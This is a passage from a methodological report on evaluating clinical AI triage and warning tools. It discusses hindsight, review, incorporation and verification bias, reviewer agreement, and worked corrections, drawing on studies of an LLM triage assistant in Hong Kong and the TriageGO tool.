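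Asking for the judgements in two steps would avoid most of this conflict. Before learning the diagnosis, reviewers would rate whether the decision was reasonable, and they could not change that rating later. They would then learn the diagnosis, rate the potential harm and add any danger they had missed. This change would be practical because the clinicians in this study already rated checkpoints in order and could not revise a rating after submitting it. Reviewers would also need guides organised by symptom, such as chest pain, because a guide for coronary disease reveals the diagnosis.

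Hindsight bias is more likely to distort the rates in this study than the gap between the two versions of the record. Qwen had the diagnosis in both, so any general tendency to judge too harshly would raise both rates. The bias might even narrow the gap if Qwen graded full-record decisions more leniently when they matched the diagnosis.

There is less evidence on whether a language model can ignore an outcome it has been given. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) cites work in which models' comparisons of clinical timelines shifted with the outcome, consistent with hindsight bias. Written warnings may not help much. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026), telling a model to disregard an earlier score did not reduce that score's influence, though the test covered only one model and one task. Having Qwen rate the same decisions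 with and without the diagnosis would test the four rules directly.

### How far the ratings can be trusted

The rates in the comparison come from Qwen alone, which was much stricter than the clinicians. Across the study's three sets of cases, Qwen rated 50.0% of the sampled decisions potentially unsafe, compared with 23.5% for the clinicians. Among stepwise runs at the Chinese hospital that ended in an acceptable diagnosis, the clinicians found an unacceptable decision in 24.8%, and Qwen found one in about 47%. The true stepwise rate is therefore probably well below 55.3%. The 88.7% is harder to correct because the clinicians did not rate any full-record runs.

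This strictness causes more error when we count runs with at least one unacceptable decision, for the same reason that longer stays produce more false alarms. A reviewer who wrongly rejects one in ten acceptable decisions, at random, would find fault with about a third of runs that contain four decisions, all acceptable.

The clinicians did not agree closely with each other either. In a pilot, ten annotators with clinical backgrounds each rated the same 50 decisions. Chen and colleagues measured their agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which allows for the agreement that reviewers would reach by chance:

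kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. Suppose two reviewers each call 30% of decisions unacceptable. If they chose at random, they would agree 58% of the time (0.3² + 0.7²). If they actually agreed 60% of the time, kappa would be 0.02 / 0.42, or about 0.05.

| Judgement in the pilot | Fleiss' kappa |
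|---|---|
| Did the decision contain an error? | 0.28 |
| Could it cause moderate or severe harm? | 0.16 |
| Was it unacceptable? | 0.04 |

The annotators agreed least on whether a particular decision was unacceptable, which is the judgement the main comparison relies on. They agreed on it only slightly more often than expected by chance.

The pilot was a hard test, though, because the AI review had already picked out each of the 50 decisions as a system's first error, leaving few clearly good ones on which everyone could agree. *Validating adverse events in administrative healthcare data in Ireland* also cautions that kappa can understate agreement, so it reports the plain percentage as well. Its reviewers, who looked for defined events in patients' charts, agreed at least 90% of the time. Broad judgements of quality are harder to agree on. In *An instrument for quality assurance in work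 capacity evaluation*, reviewers of written medical assessments reached a reliability of only 0.39 on the main item, and the paper notes that reviews based on records rarely do well by the usual standards.

For the main study, Chen and colleagues had three annotators rate each sampled decision and took the middle rating. A senior physician decided when the ratings were far apart or an annotator disputed a critical action, which happened for 23.0% of decisions. This makes an overall rate more dependable than any single verdict. Random disagreement can't easily explain a 33-point gap, because errors that are equally common in both versions of the record tend to shrink a real difference. But adding reviewers does not reduce hindsight bias if they all know the diagnosis.

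## A Hong Kong triage assistant and the blinding of those who set the right answer

The clinicians in the cardiology replay knew each patient's final diagnosis when they rated the AI systems' decisions. In *Multi-Evidence Clinical Reasoning With Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Emergency Triage*, Wong and Wong (2026) tested a language model on triage notes from Princess Margaret Hospital in Hong Kong. Senior nurses set the correct answers by judging how urgent each case was from the triage information alone, without knowing the final diagnosis. Wong and Wong also graded the same patients by what happened to them afterwards, so the study tests the tool against two reference standards.

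### How the assistant works

Hong Kong's public emergency departments sort patients into five categories. The target waits for categories 1 to 5 are 0, 10, 30, 120 and 180 minutes, respectively.

The assistant uses DeepSeek-V3, a general-purpose language model, with no extra training. For each patient, it looks up to two sections of the official triage guidelines and a few similar cases from a database of 3,000 other visits, with the categories nurses gave them. It makes separate recommendations from the general category definitions, the guidelines and the past cases, then reconciles them into one category. Wong and Wong compared it with the same model given only the category definitions (the "plain model" below).

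For the test set, the researchers picked one day at random from each month of 2023 and 20 patients from each day, then lost four to errors in case numbers, which left 236. The database of other visits came from 2024, so the assistant looked up visits that happened after the ones being tested, which no live tool could do. Wong and Wong chose this order to see whether the tool still works when staff change how they write notes. Using later visits probably did little harm, because the look-up supplied other patients' triage notes and the same edition of the guidelines applied in both years.

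### What the nurses could see

Two nurses, each with more than ten years of emergency experience, independently categorised every patient, and a third senior nurse settled their disagreements. These nurses and the people who later graded the patients by outcome were blinded to different information.

| Information | Nurses setting the category | People grading by outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Complaint, condition on arrival, vital signs, history | Visible | Vital signs visible, as part of the definition |
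| Original nurse's triage category | Hidden | Hidden |
| Later tests, diagnosis, treatment and events | Hidden | Outcome data visible |
| The model's answer | Hidden, by implication | Hidden |

The last row is less certain for the nurses. Wong and Wong state explicitly that the people grading outcomes saw no model output, but they say only that the nurses saw nothing except the triage information, which would rule out the model's answers.

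Hiding the original category stopped the nurses from simply endorsing a colleague's choice, and hiding later events protected them from hindsight bias. The nurses also had the same information as the model.

### Agreement with the nurses

The assistant chose the same category as the nurses for 80.2% of patients, and the plain model for 54.2%. Wong and Wong's main measure was quadratic weighted kappa, which treats large disagreements as worse than small ones:

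weighted kappa = 1 − (observed weighted disagreement / weighted disagreement expected by chance)

Each disagreement is weighted by the square of the number of categories between the two ratings, so a two-category error counts four times as much as a one-category error. The assistant scored 0.902 and the plain model 0.801. The plain model was wrong almost half the time, but most of its errors were small, so its score was still respectable.

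The two nurses' agreement with each other was 0.887, slightly below the assistant's agreement with their consensus. Wong and Wong describe this as performance comparable to experts, but the comparison favours the assistant. If two nurses each choose the right category for 90% of patients and make their mistakes independently, they will agree with each other on about 81%. A tool that is right for 85% would exceed that figure despite being less accurate than either nurse. Comparing each nurse with the consensus would favour the nurses, because each nurse's own vote helped to set it. An experienced nurse from outside the panel would be a fairer comparison.

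The published 95% interval for the assistant's accuracy, 79.5% to 80.8%, is also too narrow for judging the tool, because it covers only the variation between five runs on the same 236 patients. An interval that accounts for chance in which patients arrived would be roughly 75% to 85%.

Some of the assistant's lead over the plain model may come from local habit. It could use past cases to infer where nurses at this hospital draw the line between categories, and nurses at the same hospital set the right answers. Looking up past cases helped most in categories 3 and 4, where that line is hardest to draw. Matching local practice is useful to a hospital that wants consistent triage, but it is a different skill from recognising who is ill.

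### The same patients graded by outcome

Ten patients left without being seen, so the outcome analysis covered 226. Thirteen of these had a severe course, defined by very abnormal vital signs, reduced consciousness, emergency surgery or a similar intervention, or death. Another 117 needed hospital admission or substantial treatment, such as intravenous drugs. The remaining 96 needed neither. Wong and Wong counted categories 1 to 3 as a flag and the first two groups, 130 patients, as having the outcome.

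| Who set the category | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant | 95.4% (124 of 130) | 80% (77 of 96) |
| Plain model | 93.8% (122 of 130) | 69% (66 of 96) |
| Original triage nurses | 90.0% (117 of 130) | 81% (78 of 96) |

The assistant was more sensitive than the original nurses, and the difference was statistically significant (p = 0.02). The test statistic implies that it flagged seven ill patients whom the nurses had not, and missed none whom they had flagged. This is encouraging, but the size of the difference could easily change because it rests on seven patients at one hospital.

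The plain model was far behind the assistant when judged by the nurses' labels. Judged by outcomes, it found almost as many ill patients as the assistant did, and more than the original nurses, because it tended to rate patients as too urgent. When Wong and Wong merged the categories into immediate (1 and 2), urgent (3) and non-urgent (4 and 5), the plain model put 28.8% of patients in too urgent a group, against 12.7% for the assistant. Moving a patient from category 3 to category 2, or from 4 to 3, is an error by the nurses' labels. The first move makes no difference to the table above, and the second counts as a success if the hospital later admits the patient.

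The nurses' labels and the patients' outcomes also conflict in the group the assistant rated non-urgent. The nurses labelled every patient in this group non-urgent too, so by that standard the assistant made no mistakes. But 6 of the 83 patients with known outcomes went on to need admission or substantial treatment.

A tool can at best equal the nurses when their labels define the right answer. If it correctly spots danger that they missed, the test counts that as an error. Outcomes don't impose this limit, but they don't measure urgency directly. Someone with a heavy nosebleed may need help within minutes and go home an hour later, while a frail patient may need a hospital bed because nobody can care for them at home. The nurses' labels are better for testing whether a tool follows good triage practice, and outcomes for testing whether practice itself misses ill patients.

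Even with outcomes fixed, the ranking can depend on how much each kind of error counts. In Wong and Wong's harm index, placing a patient from the middle group in category 4 or 5 counted for 2 points and a false alarm for 1. The assistant scored 31, the original nurses 44 and the plain model 46, so the nurses did slightly better than the plain model. If each missed patient had counted for more than 2.4 points, the plain model would have beaten the nurses. The assistant ranks first at any sensible weight, but its lead over the nurses on this index could be due to chance (p = 0.29).

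### When the flag changes the label

Review bias occurs when knowing the model's output influences the person who sets the reference standard. It is most likely in doubtful cases. For example, a physician reading the chart of a patient with a mild fever and a borderline blood result may call the case sepsis because the chart also shows a high risk score. If an equally doubtful case has no high score, the physician is more likely to judge that the patient does not have sepsis.

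Suppose reviewers of the invented cohort can see the scores. Among the doubtful cases, they relabel 40 flagged patients from well to ill and 20 unflagged patients from ill to well.

| | Labels set without the scores | Labels set with the scores |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, ill | 180 | 220 |
| Flagged, well | 820 | 780 |
| Not flagged, ill | 120 | 100 |
| Not flagged, well | 8,880 | 8,900 |
| Sensitivity | 60% | 69% |
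| Specificity | 91.5% | 91.9% |
| Positive predictive value | 18% | 22% |

The model flagged the same 1,000 patients in both columns. The reviewers changed only 60 labels in 10,000, but each change turned one of the model's errors into a correct prediction. As with the leaked blood results, sensitivity rises much more than specificity.

### When the reference contains the model's own inputs

Incorporation bias arises when the model's output or inputs form part of the reference standard. Suppose a study counts patients as seriously ill if they die, go to intensive care or have an oxygen saturation below 90% at triage, and the model also uses that reading as an input. In the invented cohort, this definition might add 60 patients who had low readings but soon recovered. If the model had flagged 57 of them, sensitivity would rise from 60% to 66% (237 of 360). Hiding the scores from reviewers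 would not remove this bias, because the definition itself includes one of the model's inputs.

The Hong Kong outcome standard has an overlap of this kind, since very abnormal vital signs could put a patient in the severe group and the assistant also uses vital signs. The overlap does not explain the assistant's lead, because all three sets of categories flagged all 13 severe patients. Without those patients, sensitivity is still highest for the assistant, at 94.9%, compared with 93.2% for the plain model and 88.9% for the original nurses.

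The bias can also favour the comparison test. *Early-Onset Neonatal Sepsis* examines 18 studies of procalcitonin, a blood marker used to detect infection in newborns. In 10 of them, the definition of sepsis included the test that procalcitonin was compared with, such as C-reactive protein, which would tend to make the older test look better relative to procalcitonin.

### How large the effect is in published studies

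Researchers have estimated the effect of poor blinding by comparing many studies of the same tests. They usually express accuracy as a diagnostic odds ratio, which is the odds of a flag among ill patients divided by the odds of a flag among the rest. In the invented cohort this is (180 / 120) / (820 / 8,880), or about 16. It is about 25, or 1.5 times as high, with the labels that reviewers set after seeing the scores.

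*Review biases*, from the Catalog of Bias, cites a 1999 analysis by Lijmer and colleagues. In that analysis, the odds ratio was 1.3 times as high (95% interval 1.0 to 1.9) when the person interpreting the reference standard knew the test result. In the invented cohort, changing 24 flagged and 12 unflagged labels would raise the odds ratio by the same factor and give a sensitivity of 65%.

Rutjes, Reitsma and colleagues (2006) found smaller effects. Across 487 studies of medical tests, those without full blinding had an odds ratio only 1.1 times as high as fully blinded ones (interval 0.8 to 1.6). For incorporation, the ratio was 1.4 (0.7 to 2.8). Neither result is distinguishable from no effect. The same analysis did find higher accuracy in studies that collected data retrospectively, with an odds ratio 1.6 times as high (1.1 to 2.2).

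The blinding result is hard to apply to risk scores, however. Rutjes and colleagues treated two faults as one: reading the test with knowledge of the true diagnosis, and setting the diagnosis with knowledge of the test. The first can't happen when a computer calculates a score from fixed inputs. Rutjes and colleagues also had no information on blinding for 216 of the 487 studies. *Design Characteristics Influence Performance of Clinical Prediction Rules in Validation* (Ban, Emparanza and colleagues, 2016) examined 287 tests of clinical scores and left blinding out of its main analysis because it was unclear in 207 of them.

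An average over all kinds of outcome may also hide the cases where blinding matters. An assessor's knowledge of the risk score can't change whether a patient died, but it can change whether the assessor counts a doubtful case as sepsis. *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials* found that unblinded assessment in treatment trials had a negligible effect when objective and subjective outcomes were pooled. For subjective yes-or-no outcomes, it exaggerated the treatment's apparent benefit, with a ratio of odds ratios of 0.64 (0.43 to 0.96, where 1 means no exaggeration).

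### Experiments on reviewers who see AI output

Experiments that show people an AI's answer before they judge a case give a more direct measure. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's influence on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

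Experience gave more protection in a smaller experiment with nine readers of brain scans. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports that inexperienced readers called 19 of 30 scans unremarkable when reading alone, but only 7 of 30 when the AI had wrongly marked an aneurysm. Very experienced readers called 19 of 30 unremarkable either way. Because results differ this much, researchers can't assume that senior reviewers will ignore a score they have seen.

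Some researchers have looked for the effect and found almost none. In *Digital Registrar*, pathologists extracted facts from 893 cancer reports after a language model had filled in provisional answers. They also labelled 196 of the reports without the model's answers. The kappa values in the two conditions differed by an average of 0.015, with a median difference of zero. Pathology reports usually state their facts plainly, though, which leaves less room for influence than there is in judging urgency. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) found that suggestions swayed crowdworkers on a deliberately ambiguous task, but the experiment did not include experts.

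Chart review is slow, which gives testers a practical reason to show reviewers an AI's answer. In a randomised experiment in *An agentic AI system enhances clinical detection of immune-related adverse events*, AI help cut the median time for research staff to label a clinical note from 428 seconds to 242. Staff who had the help also labelled more accurately and agreed with each other more often. The higher agreement is weak evidence of quality, because two people who follow the same suggestion will agree even when it is wrong.

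The accuracy gain is more persuasive, but only if the correct answers were set independently of the AI. In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026) found that the benefit of AI help shrank to 2.4 percentage points (78.4% without it, 80.8% with it) when they scored people's labels for 27 medical images against a standard set by an independent radiologist. This difference could be due to chance.

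### How to blind a chart review

The steps below are for a study in which people read charts to decide who was ill.

1. Give reviewers a copy of each chart without scores, alerts or colour coding. Someone outside the panel should prepare the copies and search the notes for the tool's name.

2. Mix flagged and unflagged charts in random order, and do not tell reviewers the proportions. If the study reviews only a sample of charts, the analysis has to weight them back to the full population.

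3. Have each reviewer label every chart alone and submit the label before any discussion, as the Hong Kong nurses did. Publish how often these first labels agreed.

4. Fix the reference standard before anyone sees the model's answers. The team behind *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a language-labelling project, showed annotators the model's output only after their first judgement. That protects the first label but not later revisions. If reviewers reopen only the yes-or-no labels on which they and the model differ, every change they make will favour the model.

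5. After each label, ask the reviewer to guess whether the model flagged the patient and to give a reason.

In step 5, a reviewer can guess better than a coin toss without having seen any trace of the model. Suppose a reviewer reads 100 flagged and 100 unflagged charts from the invented cohort, and guesses "flagged" whenever the patient was ill and "unflagged" otherwise. About 18 of the flagged patients and 1 of the unflagged ones were ill, so the reviewer would be right for about 117 of the 200 charts, or 58%. A result well above that would suggest a leak. The reviewers' stated reasons are often more useful than the percentage, because a reason such as "the note mentions an alert" can show what leaked.

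A study can also measure the bias directly by having a second group label some of the same charts with the scores visible. The difference between the two sets of labels shows how much seeing the scores would have changed the result.

### Why notes can reveal an alert

Removing the score may not be enough to blind reviewers if clinicians were using the tool when they wrote the chart. Suppose the tool flags a patient at 10:10. At 10:14 the nurse writes that she has told the physician about a high sepsis risk, and at 10:20 the physician orders a blood culture from a menu that opens with the alert. A reviewer who works in that department could still recognise this sequence if the tester deleted the alert.

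Deleting the nurse's sentence removes the most obvious clue, but the culture and its timing remain. The tester can't remove those without removing evidence that the reviewer needs to decide whether the patient had sepsis. A word search for the tool's name will also miss paraphrases, such as a physician's note of "concern for sepsis on screening."

The safest charts were written before the hospital introduced the tool, or while it ran without staff seeing its output. The Hong Kong assistant had never run in the department, so its answers could not have influenced the 2023 notes. If neither kind of record exists, someone outside the panel should read a sample of the prepared charts and try to tell which patients the tool had flagged.

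### What the guidelines ask for

TRIPOD+AI is a reporting checklist for studies of prediction models. According to the *TRIPOD+AI Expanded Checklist* (2024), authors should state when staff measured each input, which should be no later than the moment the model is meant to be used. They should define the outcome and its time horizon, and report how and when it was assessed, along with any steps taken to blind the assessors. To rule out incorporation bias, they may also need to confirm that no input helped to define the outcome.

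The checklist says that outcome assessors should be blind to the model's inputs, which is difficult in a chart review. Physicians deciding whether a patient had sepsis need the temperature and blood pressure, which are usually inputs too. Hiding all the inputs is therefore often impractical, though the model's output can be hidden. The checklist also advises reporting what information the assessors had, which at least lets readers judge how much it overlapped with the model's inputs.

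PROBAST+AI is a tool for assessing the risk of bias in studies of prediction models. It updates the original PROBAST, which reviewers use to check whether every input would be available when the model is used. They also check whether researchers assessed the inputs without knowing the outcome, determined the outcome without knowing the inputs, and kept the inputs out of the outcome's definition. Finally, they check whether the time between measuring the inputs and determining the outcome was appropriate.

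STARD-AI adapts STARD, a reporting checklist for studies of diagnostic tests, to AI. Under STARD, authors should report whether the people interpreting the test knew the reference standard's result, and whether those applying the reference standard knew the test result. Catalog of Bias adds that if blinding was impossible, authors should state how this might have affected sensitivity and specificity.

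Many papers do not give enough detail to answer these questions. *Methodological conduct of prognostic prediction models developed using machine learning in oncology* found that only 7 of 62 studies reported keeping the outcome from whoever assessed the inputs during development. In *Methodological Quality of Prognostic Models for Periodontitis*, a review of models for gum disease, 4 of 20 studies met that condition, two of them because they had recorded the inputs before the outcome occurred. Triage vital signs are usually protected in the same way, provided nobody edits them later. Labels that reviewers assign years afterwards lack this protection, so a triage study needs to state exactly what the reviewers could see.

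## TriageGO and the problem of testing a tool that already changes care

Unlike the Hong Kong assistant, TriageGO, a triage tool developed at Johns Hopkins University in Baltimore, is already in daily use. It has advised nurses at the university's main hospital since October 2016. Its advice can change which patients staff test and how soon they treat them, so anyone who now tests the tool on that hospital's records is partly measuring the tool's own effects.

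### From triage form to recommended level

TriageGO uses what a nurse has at the end of triage: age, sex, means of arrival, chief complaint, five vital signs and the patient's active medical problems. Teeple, Smith and colleagues, in *Exploring the impact of missingness on racial disparities in predictive performance*, describe a version made up of three random forests. Each one predicts a different outcome:

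- critical illness, meaning death in hospital or direct admission to intensive care
- an emergency procedure, such as surgery, within 12 hours of leaving the emergency department
- admission to hospital

The tool converts the three probabilities into one level from 1 to 5. In the version Teeple and colleagues describe, a 15% risk of either critical illness or an emergency procedure places a patient in level 1, and a 10% risk separates level 2 from level 3. The probability of admission sorts the remaining patients into levels 3 to 5. The developers fit the models separately for each hospital.

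The recommendation appears in the patient's record within seconds, with a short explanation, and the nurse can choose a different level. By late 2022, three Johns Hopkins emergency departments used the tool, as did hospitals in Florida and Connecticut, according to Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Tool Developed to Assist with Triage in the Emergency Department* (2022).

### Tests on old records

Levin, Toerper and colleagues tested an early version of TriageGO on 172,726 past visits to urban and community emergency departments (*Machine-Learning-Based Electronic Triage More Accurately Differentiates Patients With Respect to Clinical Outcomes*, 2018). The AUROCs ranged from 0.73 to 0.92. Nurses had put more than 65% of the patients at level 3, so the researchers mainly wanted to know whether the tool could divide that group.

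For this comparison, the tool was set to assign the same share of patients to each level as the nurses had. It moved 14,326 patients up from level 3. Of these, 6.2% needed critical care or an emergency procedure, compared with 1.7% at level 3, and 45.4% needed admission, compared with 18.9%. The patients it moved up were clearly sicker, but because the shares were fixed, it had to move one patient down for each one it moved up. That exchange is safe only if few of the patients it moved down became critically ill.

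Levin and colleagues also compared the tool's predictions with raised levels of lactate and troponin, a protein that leaks from damaged heart muscle. Even without a tool in use, these two outcomes partly depend on whom doctors choose to test.

The list of active medical problems is the input most likely to leak later information, because staff add to it during the visit. Teeple and colleagues measured the effect of these additions, although they mainly studied whether gaps in the list affect Black and white patients differently. They built a model like TriageGO from 61,782 visits to Johns Hopkins Hospital and tested it twice, first with each patient's list as it stood at triage and then with the list from the end of the visit.

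The later list raised the AUROC by 0.027 to 0.058, depending on the outcome and patient group. For critical illness at the 10% threshold, sensitivity rose from 33% to 42% among Black patients and from 30% to 42% among white patients. Specificity fell by one to two percentage points because the longer list also raised the predicted risk of many patients who stayed well. Some of the added entries were old conditions that nobody had recorded before. A triage model could not have used those either, so a test should leave them out.

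An information cutoff prevents this leak but can't remove another complication in the same data. The visits took place between October 2016 and October 2017, the first year the hospital used TriageGO. This probably has little effect on Teeple and colleagues' comparison, since both halves use the same patients and outcomes, but it would be a more serious problem for a study that used these records to estimate the tool's sensitivity.

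### Before and after the tool arrived

AHRQ's *HopScore*, a project summary from the US health research agency that funded the work, describes the first evaluation in live use at Johns Hopkins. Researchers compared patients from before and after the tool's introduction. Afterwards, patients saw a physician or other provider 10 minutes sooner and staff decided on admission 58 minutes sooner, but the time from arrival to discharge did not change. The triage levels nurses chose matched the tool's 80% of the time. If nurses saw the recommendation before choosing a level, they may have deferred to it in some of those cases.

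Taylor, Chmura and colleagues (2025) published a later, larger study in *NEJM AI*, covering three emergency departments of the Yale New Haven health system in Connecticut. The departments introduced TriageGO on different dates between May 2021 and April 2023, and the study compared the 180 days before each start with the 180 days after it. *AI-Based Triage Decision Support* (Levin, Steinhart and colleagues, 2026), an analysis of the tool's finances, gives the study's main figures.

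| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Visits | 83,404 | 91,244 |
| Levels 1 and 2 | 27.3% | 24.9% |
| Level 3 | 48.8% | 39.7% |
| Levels 4 and 5 | 23.9% | 35.4% |
| Median time in the department | 311 minutes | 292 minutes |

Nurses sent many more patients to the fast-track areas for minor problems. The median stay fell by 19 minutes, and the researchers attributed about 16 of those to the tool after adjusting for other differences. The number of patients at levels 1 and 2 hardly changed (22,769 before and 22,721 after), although visits rose by more than 9%. Whether that was safe depends on how many critically ill patients the nurses put at level 3 or below, which is harder to measure after deployment than before.

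The comparison is weaker because the "before" and "after" periods cover different seasons. A department that started in mid-May 2021 contributes a winter and spring to the "before" group and a summer and autumn to the "after" group. One that started in early April 2023 contributes an autumn and winter before and a spring and summer after. Winter brings more respiratory infections, and the winter of 2020–21 was also the worst of the pandemic. Adjustment can remove some of these differences, but *AI-Based Triage Decision Support* acknowledges that unmeasured ones may remain.

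Many of the researchers had a financial interest in the tool. Levin and Eric Hamrock founded a company, StoCastic, around it in 2017, and four of the 2018 paper's ten authors, including both founders, listed the company as an affiliation. Beckman Coulter, a diagnostics firm, later bought StoCastic, and Radiometer now sells the tool. Beckman Coulter and Radiometer both belong to the Danaher Corporation, which funded the financial analysis. Levin and Jeremiah Hinson, another developer, work for a Danaher subsidiary, and they and the university are entitled to royalties. Taylor reported research funding from Beckman Coulter.

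These ties don't make the results wrong, but they matter because a before-and-after study leaves researchers many choices about periods and adjustments, and a lot of money depends on the answer. According to the financial analysis, if a tool shortens stays by 5% in a crowded department, the hospital could pay up to $66.02 a visit for it without losing money, or up to $4.69 under a different way of counting costs. A test by people with no stake in TriageGO would be more useful than another study from the same group.

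### How a tool changes the records

Suppose TriageGO recommends level 2 at 10:10 for a man with chest pain whom the nurse would have put at level 3. He gets a bed at once, a physician orders a troponin test at 10:20, and the result reveals a small heart attack. Without the recommendation, he might have waited three hours, felt better and gone home, and his record would have shown no serious illness.

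The tool affected whether anyone discovered his illness. In another patient, it might lead to earlier treatment that prevents a transfer to intensive care or a death. Limiting the test to information known at triage solves neither problem, because both effects change the outcome the tester later compares with the score.

*A global log for medical AI* (2025), which describes a system that records how medical AI behaves in use, provides some direct evidence for the extra testing. In the four hours after an alarm from BEACON, a model that predicts respiratory failure among other conditions, staff ordered tests 74% of the time, compared with 60% in randomly chosen periods. Patients with an alarm were presumably sicker, so they might have had more tests anyway, and the paper does not claim that the alarms caused the difference.

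BEACON's alarms can also change its later inputs. The model uses a recent laboratory order as a sign that clinicians are worried, so an alarm that prompts a test can help keep the next score high. The same could happen with CONCERN, a hospital warning score that, according to Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives*, draws on how often and when nurses check a patient. If a high score leads nurses to check more often, those extra checks feed into later scores. This loop matters less for TriageGO because it gives its recommendation at triage.

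The evidence for earlier treatment comes from the vendor. Beckman Coulter's *How Yale New Haven is Enhancing Emergency Care with AI* reports that emergency patients with chest pain had heart procedures three hours sooner. If the report is accurate and TriageGO caused the change, some of those patients probably avoided the outcomes the tool predicts.

### When flagged patients get checked more often

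Verification bias arises when flagged patients are more likely than unflagged ones to have their true condition checked. Clinicians can cause it by ordering more tests for flagged patients. Researchers can also cause it by reviewing more of the flagged patients' charts, which they may do because reading charts is slow and most of the ill patients are among those flagged.

Suppose reviewers of the invented cohort read all 1,000 flagged charts but only a random 450 (5%) of the 9,000 unflagged ones. Those 450 charts would contain about 6 of the 120 ill patients the model missed.

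| Charts reviewed | Outcome | No outcome | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 180 | 820 | 1,000 |
| Not flagged | 6 | 444 | 450 |
| Total | 186 | 1,264 | 1,450 |

This table gives a sensitivity of 180 / 186, or 97%, and a specificity of 444 / 1,264, or 35%. The true figures are 60% and 91.5%. The table omits most of the patients the model missed and most of those it correctly did not flag.

The standard correction, which Begg and Greenes published in 1983, starts from the figures that the uneven sampling has not distorted. The share of patients who are ill is p₁ = 180 / 1,000 = 0.18 among those flagged and p₀ = 6 / 450 = 0.0133 among those not flagged. The tester also knows the share of all patients the model flagged, f = 0.1, because calculating it requires no chart review.

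The share of all patients who are both flagged and ill is f × p₁, and the share who are unflagged and ill is (1 − f) × p₀. Sensitivity is the first of these divided by their sum:

sensitivity = f p₁ / (f p₁ + (1 − f) p₀) = 0.018 / (0.018 + 0.012) = 60%

The same reasoning for patients without the outcome gives specificity:

specificity = (1 − f)(1 − p₀) / ((1 − f)(1 − p₀) + f(1 − p₁)) = 0.888 / (0.888 + 0.082) = 91.5%

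In effect, each reviewed chart from the unflagged group stands for 20 patients, so the 6 ill patients become 120.

The correction can be almost as large in published studies. *Operational performance of the 2023 World Heart Federation screening criteria* evaluates ultrasound screening for rheumatic heart disease. Few people with a negative result had a full examination. Correcting for this lowered sensitivity from 78.8% to 55.6% and raised specificity from 89.5% to 96.5%. Positive predictive value stayed at 23.7% because it depends only on patients with a positive result.

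### Six charts and a wide interval

The corrected sensitivity depends heavily on the number of ill patients in the small sample of unflagged charts. Another random 450 charts could easily contain 3 or 10 ill patients instead of 6. The 95% interval for 6 in 450 is about 0.5% to 2.9%, or 44 to 259 missed patients among the 9,000. Sensitivity could therefore be from about 41% to 80%, while specificity stays between 91.4% and 91.6%.

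Studies don't always report this uncertainty correctly. *An Online Tool for Correcting Performance Measures of Electronic Phenotyping Algorithms* (Bhasin, Bielinski and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which an algorithm flags 100 of 1,100 patients, and reviewers read 50 charts each from the flagged and unflagged groups. Three of the 50 unflagged patients reviewed are ill. The correction lowers sensitivity from 94.2% to 62.0%, with an interval of 55% to 68%. But the paper also gives an interval of 2.1% to 16.2% for the share of unflagged patients who are ill, and that range alone would allow a sensitivity from 38% to 82%.

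The intervals are appropriately wide in some clinical studies. *Diagnostic Indications and Endoscopic Correlates of Fecal Occult Blood Testing* compares a test for hidden blood in hospital patients' stools with colonoscopy findings. Correction lowers the test's sensitivity from 95.2% to 78.3%, with an interval of 49.7% to 100%. *An effective screening tool for uncovering degenerative cervical myelopathy* gives a corrected sensitivity of 87.4%, with an interval of 67.1% to 100%, for a questionnaire that screens for spinal cord compression in the neck. In that study, 82.6% of patients with a positive result had a scan, but only 19.8% of those with a negative result did.

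Reviewing 1,800 unflagged charts, containing about 24 ill patients, would narrow the interval for the invented cohort to about 50% to 70%. A tester who can review only 1,450 charts in total could still narrow it to roughly 47% to 72% by reading a random 500 flagged charts and 950 unflagged ones. This split helps because the missed patients are the main source of uncertainty. Testers can narrow the interval further by reading a larger share of the charts that scored just below the threshold, where missed patients are most common, and weighting each group to account for the share read.

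### What the correction assumes

Begg and Greenes' method assumes that, among patients with the same test result, those who were checked are as likely to be ill as those who were not. Statisticians call this assumption "missing at random". It holds when the charts to check are drawn at random, but is usually false when clinicians decide whom to check.

Suppose a tester uses only patients who had a particular blood test, and that staff ordered it for all the flagged patients and for 450 unflagged ones who looked unwell. If 60 of those 450 were ill, the correction would multiply the 60 by 20, giving 1,200 missed patients instead of 120. The corrected sensitivity would be 13%, which is further from the truth than the uncorrected 75% (180 / 240).

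A more elaborate method doesn't remove this problem. *Partial verification bias correction using scaled inverse probability resampling* (Arifin and Yusof, 2025) compared several corrections, including Begg and Greenes' formulas, weighting each checked patient, and multiple imputation, which fills in the missing diagnoses many times from the pattern in the known ones. The paper's new resampling methods gave results comparable to the existing ones, but all of these methods assumed that data were missing at random, and in the simulations the chance of being checked depended only on the test result.

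Testers can make the assumption more plausible by adjusting for other facts that influenced the clinicians, such as age or blood pressure, but they cannot adjust for concerns that a physician never recorded. The rheumatic heart disease study adjusted for age, sex, weight and school grade.

### When a correct warning prevents the outcome

If staff treat flagged patients early enough to prevent some of the outcomes, even a perfect check of every chart will understate the model's accuracy. Of the 300 patients in the invented cohort who would deteriorate under ordinary care, the model flags 180. Suppose earlier treatment prevents deterioration in a third of those 180. The records then show 120 flagged and 120 unflagged patients who deteriorated, so recorded sensitivity falls from 60% to 50%, although the model's scores are unchanged.

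| Share of flagged deteriorations prevented | Recorded sensitivity | Recorded specificity | Recorded positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 91.5% | 18% |
| One third | 50% | 91.0% | 12% |
| Two thirds | 33% | 90.4% | 6% |
| All | 0% | 89.9% | 0% |

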